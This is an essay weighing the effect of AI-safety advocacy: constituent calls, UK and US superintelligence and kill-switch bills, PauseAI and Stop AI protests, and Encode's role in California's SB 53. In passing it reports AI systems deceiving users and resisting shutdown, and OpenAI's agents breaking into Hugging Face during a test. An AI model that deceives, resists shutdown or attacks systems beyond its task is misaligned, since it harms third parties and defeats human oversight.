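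Letters and calls might work by telling legislators what voters want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008, when the governor had called a special session on his spending plans. They asked 10,690 residents for their opinions and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted, according to *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). An ordinary person can't run a survey that large, but they can send a legislator an existing local poll. Since most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, such a poll would probably favour caution.

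Getting a meeting with someone senior is harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group told a random set of offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports that senior officials were available three to four times as often for known donors. The experiment measured access, not votes, but it suggests that a visitor who isn't known to be a donor should expect to meet a junior aide.

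*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four other experiments, in which interest groups lobbied members of two state legislatures with no detectable effect. Because the lobbying came from organised groups rather than constituents, these results are more relevant to ControlAI's briefings than to its emails. They are still a reason to suspect that the two successful campaigns were better than average.

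### From state bills to AI law

New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, who each represent about 3,500 people and have almost no staff. A handful of emails could easily be the most a member gets about any bill that week. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 people and has staff who stop most messages from reaching the member. Smoking and bullying were also familiar subjects, and a legislator could vote for either bill without opposing the president or a rich industry.

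A bill in Utah shows how much difference that can make. It would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee with no votes against. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate. Calls that could persuade an undecided legislator on school bullying might not persuade one whose party leaders have just received a letter like that.

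AI may be easier in one respect, because many legislators have not yet formed an opinion about it and undecided people are easier to persuade. García Martínez says parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down. Such surprise was more common in 2025 than after the incidents of summer 2026, though, and party leaders have since taken public positions.

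Nobody has run such an experiment on a national AI bill. The effect would probably be much smaller than 12 or 20 points, but there is no good way to estimate how much smaller.

### What a day of effort might be worth

Suppose someone spends a day calling their representative in Congress about an AI bill and persuading four friends in the same district to call too. None of the friends would have called otherwise. The experiment in Michigan gives a starting point, but the other figures here are invented.

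- If it takes 30 calls to produce the 12-point effect, each call adds 0.4 points and five add 2 points.
- If calls about AI are only a tenth as effective, the day makes the representative 0.2 points more likely to vote for the bill.
- If the bill has a 10% chance of reaching a vote, and a 1% chance of then being decided by a single vote, the representative's vote is pivotal one time in 1,000.
- The day therefore raises the chance that the bill passes by 0.002 × 0.001, or 2 in a million.

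In the first section's example, a law that cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. A 2-in-a-million chance of passing that law is therefore worth 160 expected lives, or 32 if the law has a 40% chance of doing equal harm instead.

As a rough check, the British emails won one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 sent, which gives five emails a 0.25% to 0.5% chance of winning a signature. That is close to the 0.2 percentage points estimated above for a vote. But a signature is easier to get than a vote, so that estimate may still be too high.

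The effect of a call depends heavily on the representative, and it is almost nothing if the member already sponsors the bill or will certainly oppose it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. For a bill that President Trump opposes, an undecided Republican's constituents have far more influence than people in a safe Democratic district. Someone in a safe district might do more good by asking a friend in an undecided member's district to call.

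### The British bill and the government's answer

ControlAI's campaign led to action in Parliament as well as signatures. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, a peer asked the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). ControlAI also helped draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel and ten others proposed in March. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The government rejected the idea.

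On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the authorities. It would ban such systems and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning whatever could be used to build them.

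The government said the same day that it would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government again called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its next debate on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected this one to get little further.

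On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). That month a Commons committee called for an AI safety law in the next session and a regulator able to pause dangerous training (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Burnham then told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

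It is hard to credit constituents with that last change. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentions a recent attack on the welfare department. Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed legislators by then. ControlAI can claim much more credit for the bill, since it wrote the text, and probably for the January debates, which came before those events.

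Two British climate campaigns give some idea of the gap between winning legislators' support and passing a law. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign for binding climate targets. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Zero Hour, a later campaign for a stronger climate law, won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers over five and a half years, but its bill did not pass. ControlAI had 93 supporters in Parliament in May, though it had been recruiting for much less time.

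Ministers decide whether the government supports a bill, but ControlAI mostly meets people who aren't ministers. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour it between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Three proposals in Congress

The American equivalent of Sobel's bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September. The Turkish news site Mynet reports in *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* that ControlAI advised on it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, create a federal Department of AI and pause work on advanced systems until the department writes safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), violators could face up to 20 years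 in prison, and employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill.

The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably trained with about twice that many, so the pause would also cover models well below today's best.

The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and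 earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on audits and incident reports, but the original version would also stop states from adding their own. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the change.

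| Bill | Introduced | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | 23 July | In a House committee |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | 8 September | Not law; the government opposes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Announced 23 September | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | 2026 | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it |

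None of these had become law by the start of December, and neither country had a national law specifically to control the most capable AI systems. The Kill Switch Act has the best chance. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before then. Moran also helps lead a new group of more than two dozen House members from both parties who plan to write AI safety laws. A constituent could ask a representative to sponsor the bill or join the group, and either request is small enough for a busy office to grant.

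### The case against these laws

Opponents say Congress would write a bad law if it acted in a panic. Speaker Mike Johnson wants legislators to treat AI as they treated earlier technologies, without stifling innovation. He wants them to begin by meeting the heads of the AI companies, an idea he had suggested to Trump, according to The Straits Times.

The Kill Switch Act supports his point about haste. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have covered the event that prompted it. But committees exist partly to fix such mistakes, and this gap is a better reason to amend the bill than to have no law.

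Senator John Kennedy wants companies rather than officials to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. That would leave the decision with a company that may lose a great deal of money by shutting its product down. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, says a switch is "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring and a switch could work together, since somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving before anyone can turn it off.

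The objection about China is harder to answer. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican who supports a kill switch, says a worldwide pause would be difficult to enforce and "China's not going to stop". Lieu agrees that slowing down is not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. So a constituent who asks only for "AI safety" may get a sincere promise of support from a legislator who opposes any slowdown.

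Like Karnofsky, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that building superintelligence first would not protect America. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes agreements with other countries and measures to deter any that refuse. He would let other AI development continue, including for defence. 80,000 Hours suggests that the United States could show China the evidence of danger, offer to relax its limits on chip exports, or threaten to race if China won't slow down too.

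These replies are convincing about what would happen if someone built an AI that nobody could control, but less so about whether China would agree to stop and whether anyone could check that it had. A ban in one country could also move the work to another. Both the British and American bills try to deal with this by requiring their governments to seek a worldwide treaty, but neither bill can make other countries sign.

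## Protests and hunger strikes outside AI companies

Legislators' offices mostly deal with their own constituents, but anyone can protest outside an AI company. PauseAI began doing this in 2023. According to Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, the movement in London started with a protest by two men. Two years later, it could bring dozens of people to protest outside Google.

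### The late safety report at Google DeepMind

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to publish its safety assessments of its most capable models and to say whether outsiders, including governments, had helped test them. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

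PauseAI's protest took place on 30 June outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. About 60 people reportedly came, although PauseAI's event page showed 100 sign-ups, and they staged a mock trial of the company. PauseAI (2025) says it ultimately wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, but it asked Google for three much smaller things:

- to count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
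- to publish a timetable for future safety reports;
- to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Google DeepMind told Loubser's local newspaper that it would keep developing its testing and reporting, but it didn't accept any of the demands. PauseAI's British members then emailed their MPs, and in August 60 parliamentarians signed the open letter described in the previous section. The letter repeated the three demands and received international coverage. Google said that it was keeping its promises, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). It also gave TIME the names of three outside testers, but said that the British government's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

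The order of events, partly from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, helps to show what the protest could have caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report |
| 9 April | Nolan and Kahn report the omission |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short report that doesn't mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds a longer report that mentions outside testers but doesn't name them |
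| 30 June | PauseAI protests |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the letter, and TIME reports the testers' names |
| November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and its safety results together |
| December | Google DeepMind names outside testers of Gemini 3 |

The protest came too late to have caused either of the April reports. The letter is more likely to have led Google to name the testers, because Google had not answered an earlier press question about government testing. The improvement with Gemini 3 is harder to explain. Zvi welcomed the prompt safety results but complained that Google still hadn't named the testers. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three organisations in December. By then Google had signed a European Union code of practice that requires companies to report on the risks of powerful new models, so it had a reason to improve that was unrelated to PauseAI.

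Suppose there is a 10% chance that the protest and the letter together made Google name its testers. If only the 60 protesters get credit, each had on average a 1-in-600 share of that result. The true share is smaller, because the MPs and the people who emailed them also deserve credit. That is still reasonable for an afternoon's work, though the result was small. The letter may also have had a longer-term effect through Ben Lake, who signed it and led the Commons debate on advanced AI 15 months later, though he may already have been interested in the subject.

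### Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to negotiate an end to the global AI race. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives, and said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him.

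Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind a few days later. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day (Dazed, 2025). Trazzi's request was easier to grant. He asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did too. He fainted, and ended his strike after about a week on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his body "was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Amodei had not responded, and neither company stopped its work.

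Three people attracted reporters in two countries. A hunger strike is also strong evidence of sincerity because it is so hard to endure, but Amodei had little reason to doubt that the strikers were sincere. He had himself signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He and Reichstadter disagreed about whether that risk meant Anthropic should stop, and the hunger strike gave him no new information about that. A meeting would have taken very little of his time, though he may have worried that agreeing to one would encourage more hunger strikes.

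### Stop AI's blockades

Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI with Sam Kirchner in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law in protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI demands a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI.

On 22 February 2025 several of its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026). When they refused to move, the police cited them and cut the chain.

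Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first member to stand trial in the city. She used the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour charges, but her lawyer says the judge then dismissed one on free-speech grounds.

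Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the protester was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines and fees, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on 14 August 2026, nearly 18 months after the blockade. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* says she is believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI. She may only be the first to serve a sentence, since Goldman reports that Reichstadter went to the county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

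The press paid more attention as the penalties grew. About 20 supporters came to a press conference before the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet there. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) covered the verdict, and the jailing was reported as far away as India, where NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* retold a Guardian report. But the jailing also came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when any story about AI danger was more newsworthy. Kaufmyn has since turned to City Hall, because she thinks legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

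Other protesters have continued to target the companies. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, one of the year's largest protests about the AI race, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Like Trazzi, they asked each company to pause if all the others would. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed slowing down in September, but this came just after the Hugging Face attack, their own employees' letter and Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to see how much the march six months earlier could have added.

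### Evidence from larger movements

Large crowds tend to gather where opinion is already changing, so a protest's effect is hard to measure. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) solved much of this problem by using the weather. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 places across the United States, and rain kept people at home in some of them. The researchers compared places that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, so luck largely decided which had the bigger crowds.

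The movement became stronger where the weather had been dry. People there became more supportive of its positions, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. The study estimates that each extra protester produced roughly 7 to 14 extra Republican votes in the 2010 House elections. Rain can affect politics in other ways too, so this evidence is not quite as reliable as an experiment.

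Those rallies averaged about a thousand people, and they helped a party that voters could choose the following year. The study also compares larger rallies with smaller ones in a national campaign, so it doesn't show whether a protest of 60 people outside an office achieves more than no protest.

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections, while violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

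Nonviolent protesters won the most sympathetic coverage when the police or white mobs attacked them. AI companies and the San Francisco police have responded to protesters far less aggressively. In one case, an officer offered someone a place on the pavement. Such mild responses make it difficult for protesters to produce powerful images.

For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television reports about a demonstration, varying the size of the crowd and how united, respectable and committed it seemed. Politicians moved closer to the protesters' view when the crowd was large and when it was united. Respectability and commitment mattered less. This is discouraging for hunger strikers, who show great commitment but are very few, though AI executives may not react as politicians do.

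### When extreme tactics help and when they backfire

An extreme act can get a small group into the news, but the people who hear about it may like the group less. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Some protesters were peaceful, while others used disruptive tactics such as blocking roads or damaging property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used the more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. They saw the acts as immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters who committed them.

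A moderate group may still benefit from a more extreme group in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, described two groups within the animal rights or climate movement to a total of 2,772 people. The moderate group was always the same, but people supported it more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

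Some non-experimental evidence also supports this. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which uses gentler methods. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so something else could have caused both changes.

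Both findings can be true, since a blockade may make people dislike Stop AI while making PauseAI look sensible. But the second effect depends on people knowing that the groups are separate, as the participants in the experiments did. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, Stop AI's founders had once been involved in PauseAI, and the two groups appeared together in Goldman's article about the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, which both groups condemned. Elmore had been travelling to a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress, and ended up answering questions about a man who had posted in PauseAI's public chat.

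A group can also get attention without breaking the law or going on hunger strike. According to Common Dreams, about 30 robots chanted for AI regulation outside a ministry in Warsaw in September, and Reuters shared the story.

### What a very small protest can add

The research gives little reason to expect that attending an AI protest of the size held so far will have much effect. One more person at a protest of 60 would not change how a reporter describes it. The march on Washington that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hopes to hold would be about 500 times as large as the one in San Francisco, and would give politicians much stronger evidence of public opinion.

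Unity is easier for a small group to achieve, but Stop AI did not stay united. Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both him and Reichstadter in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference before her trial.

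None of these studies tested whether a specific demand helps. The three episodes suggest that it does, because only PauseAI's campaign at Google was followed by part of what it had asked for. But 60 parliamentarians also supported that campaign, and Google could name its testers without giving up any business. Google had already promised this kind of transparency in writing, so PauseAI only had to show that the company had broken that promise.

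A few people can copy most of that method by finding a promise a company has broken, asking for one thing it can realistically do, and persuading legislators or journalists to repeat the request. They may not need a protest, since PauseAI's members could have emailed their MPs without one. The protest's main value may have been bringing together people willing to send those emails.

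## Encode: a student group that helped pass state AI laws

PauseAI wanted Google to publish its safety reports on time and say who outside the company had tested its models. Since January 2026, California law has required every large AI developer to publish a safety report by the day it releases a model, and to say how much outsiders helped assess the risks. Encode was one of the three groups that sponsored the law. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15.

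### From bail to AI

In 2018, California's legislature voted to replace cash bail with a system that would use software to help judge which defendants to release before trial. Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* recounts that the bail industry then forced a referendum on the law. Sneha Revanur had read about racial bias in such software and volunteered for the campaign against the law, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. She saw few other young people in the campaign, so she started her own group, at first called Encode Justice. Voters rejected the law by 56% to 44%, though one volunteer can't have decided the result, especially since the bail industry also opposed the law.

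The group grew to 600 students in 40 countries. Its first funding came from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, according to InfluenceWatch's critical profile *Encode Justice*. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the other two co-sponsors as Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit.

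It is hard to tell how much of SB 1047 was Encode's work. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account, credits the three co-sponsors with many of the bill's details and much of its support. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which is hostile to the bill, says the Center for AI Safety effectively drafted it. If so, the students probably contributed little to the text.

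### What a sponsor does in California

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside person or group that brings a legislator an idea or a draft and then campaigns for the bill (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, whereas in Congress that legislator is called the sponsor. The California legislature's lawyers write the official text, and the sponsor can check that it does what they wanted.

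A committee normally can't hear the bill until 30 days after its publication, which gives the sponsor time to find allies. According to the California State Assembly, citizens can find out who else supports a bill from its author's office, which keeps a list of the letters and calls it has received about the bill. The Assembly advises citizens to talk to committee members before the hearing and keep their testimony short. Members usually question ordinary citizens less harshly than lobbyists.

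Opponents then ask for changes, and the sponsor has to tell the bill's author which ones it can accept. Some amendments change a bill so much that its supporters should reconsider their position. If both houses pass the bill, the governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto it. Anyone can still write to or call the governor's office during that time.

The bill author's staff also do much of the work, including negotiating with other offices and answering the press. KQED asked legislative aides what makes a group a sponsor and got several different answers, so being called a sponsor doesn't show how much a group did.

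Sponsored bills do pass more often. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) examined California bills from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of those introduced had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. A sponsored bill was therefore at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as one without a sponsor:

(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.40 / 0.60) = 2.25

Sponsored bills were still more likely to succeed when Kroeger compared similar bills. But groups may choose bills and authors that already have a good chance, so sponsorship probably causes only part of the difference.

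### What California gave up between the two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled and to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

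Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, although, like the earlier bill, it concentrates on the largest models.

The full duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out what they must do:

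- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- follow the plan, and publish a summary of the risks with each new model;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger;
- give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company.

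The law also bars companies from punishing safety staff who report such dangers. But it sets no safety standard, so a company with a poor plan complies as long as it publishes and follows it. Wiener also made many concessions while the legislature was considering SB 53.

| | Earlier versions of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
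| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Even the largest fine is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers also have to report most kinds of incidents only if somebody has been hurt or the damage is catastrophic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so probably only a clause about models that deceive their developers could have required OpenAI to report it. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test counts as one.

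Encode's share of the credit is uncertain here too. Wiener had already written one such bill, the governor's own experts had recommended rules like these, and Anthropic supported SB 53. The state senate passed an earlier version 37–0 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), approved the final text 29–8. Neither vote was close, so the sponsors could mainly influence the wording and Newsom's decision. The public record doesn't show which clauses Encode saved.

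### OpenAI's subpoena

In August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Goldman (2025) reported the dispute in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* after Calvin described it on X.

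Calvin says OpenAI used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The subpoena demanded his private communications about SB 53. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand anything over. Calvin also accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. In a letter to Newsom's office, the company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice.

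OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said subpoenas are routine in lawsuits, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only sent comments on "harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

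The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Musk's money, but little reason to demand Calvin's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoena did not stop SB 53, but Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his career. He is a lawyer, and a student volunteer would have found it much harder to refuse the subpoena's demands.

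### The federal ban that failed 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which could have made this work useless. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition that defeated the ban. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, "instrumental" in stopping it. Blackburn had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal a day before the vote. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and more than 200 state legislators had also objected. They had their own reason to object, because the ban would have taken away some of their states' power.

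The fight was closer than the final vote suggests. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, even Cruz voted to remove the ban. No single vote decided the outcome that morning, and the important decisions had come earlier, when a few Republicans were still undecided. Encode may have helped to organise the opposition that Blackburn heard from, but its own account is the main evidence for that. Even a small contribution would matter, because the ban would have blocked SB 53 and any similar law.

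### Stronger state laws and new attempts to override them

New York followed California with the RAISE Act. State assembly member Alex Bores wrote it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of the kind California had dropped. Encode says it helped pass both laws.

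The federal government has kept trying to override, or pre-empt, such laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan to attach pre-emption to bills on children's online safety, after two failed attempts to attach it to unrelated legislation. A state may also abandon a law before anyone forces it to. Colorado replaced its AI law after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

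In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise. Their draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have faced an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

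Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that AI safety advocates disagreed about whether to accept the federal proposal. Its auditors would have judged whether a company's plan was good enough, while Illinois's auditors check only whether the company follows its plan. But the proposal would also have prevented states from strengthening their own laws on AI development for three years. The state laws had at least given supporters of regulation something to bargain with. Trahan's rewrite of the later version, the FRONTIER Act, would leave the stricter state laws in force.

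### Whether the state laws are weak or conflict

These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, which is the best reply to the charge that they are weak. Google broke no law when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, but doing the same now would break California's law. Later laws have also been stricter, which supports the decision to accept a modest bill first. But a modest law could satisfy politicians who would otherwise have passed a better one. Three laws in two years are too few to show whether modest laws more often lead to stricter ones or take their place.

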